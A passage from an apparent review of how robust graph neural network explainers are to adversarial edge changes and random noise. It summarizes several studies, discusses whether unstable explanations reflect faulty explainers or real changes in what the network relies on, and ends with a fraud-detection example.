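| Explainer | Amazon products | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21% / 42% | 35% / 65% |
| PGExplainer | 8% / 36% | 45% / 65% |
| GSAT | 12% / 32% | 26% / 70% |
| Plain gradients | 19% / 42% | 18% / 54% |
| GraphSVX | 21% / 31% | 15% / 35% |

The 70% that the paper highlights is the worst case. The random changes also had a considerable effect, especially on molecules, where two bonds are a sizeable part of the graph. Some of GNNExplainer's instability may come from its random start instead of the changed edges, since restarting it on the same graph can produce a different ranking. The main comparison does not control for this. But plain gradients have no random start, so their increase from 18% to 54% must come from the choice of edges.

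Li, Geisler and colleagues ran a similar test on seven artificial datasets with known answers. They concentrated on PGExplainer, partly because earlier work had found it the most stable explainer. Changing an average of three to seven edges per node reduced its overlap with the correct explanation by 0.09 to 0.27, for example from 0.64 to 0.38, while at most 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Flipping 15 random edges had almost no effect, but many of those edges were probably too far from the node to affect its prediction.

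Other explainers also do worse on the same altered graphs. On one dataset, GNNExplainer's overlap fell from 0.71 to 0.40, a loss of 44%. But the overlap for random scores also fell by 44%, from 0.17 to 0.10. Altering a graph can't mislead random scores, so the alterations must have made the test itself harder, perhaps because the added edges gave every method more wrong edges to choose from. On the other five datasets compared, GNNExplainer lost proportionally more than random scores did, so the alterations do seem to affect the explainer too, though by less than its raw drop in overlap.

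Ordinary noise can also lower explanation scores. In *Are Graph Neural Network Explainers Robust to Graph Noises?*, Li, Verma and colleagues added random edges to BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Mutagenicity, and explained the resulting predictions with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Gem. When they added edges only between unimportant nodes, the GCN's accuracy stayed roughly level, but deletion fidelity, retention fidelity and sparsity all got worse. The drop in sparsity is puzzling because the explanations had a fixed number of edges, which should be a smaller share of a graph with more edges. Fidelity may have changed because the network was less sure of its predictions on noisy graphs, even if the explainers worked correctly.

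### A faulty explainer or a different reason

All these tests assume that the explanation should stay the same if the prediction does. Zhao, Luo and colleagues point out in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation* that a network can produce the same output for two inputs while processing them differently. Suppose a network labels a molecule "aromatic" because of its only benzene ring, and an experimenter adds a second ring. The label stays the same, but Shapley values now correctly split the credit between the rings. An explainer that still gave all the credit to the first ring would be more stable but less accurate.

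In Li, Geisler and colleagues' experiments, the changes hardly affected the labels but moved the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, compared with 0.003 to 0.05 for random flips. Some of the change in the explanations may therefore reflect a real change in what the network relied on. Their use of known answers can't show whether this happened, because the planted pattern explains the label, and the network may have started to use the new edges instead.

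An explanation method can also easily be stable for bad reasons. A rule that always selects the edges closest to the node would hardly be affected by changes further away, but it would not depend on the neural network at all.

Rerunning the explainer on the unchanged graph shows how much of the difference between the old and new explanations could come from randomness in the explainer. An experimenter can then delete each explanation's edges separately from the altered graph. If deleting the old edges still lowers the predicted probability by 0.5, and deleting the same number of new edges lowers it by only 0.05, the new explanation is probably wrong. If the two drops are reversed, the network probably now relies on different edges. Small drops for both sets would be inconclusive, because redundant edges can hide an effect.

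The distinction matters less to some users. Li, Pang and colleagues give the example of a social network that uses a GNN to detect malicious accounts. If a malicious user connects to ordinary users, the explanation may point to those connections, and the company may then flag innocent people. This can happen even if the explanation is correct and the GNN did use the new connections.
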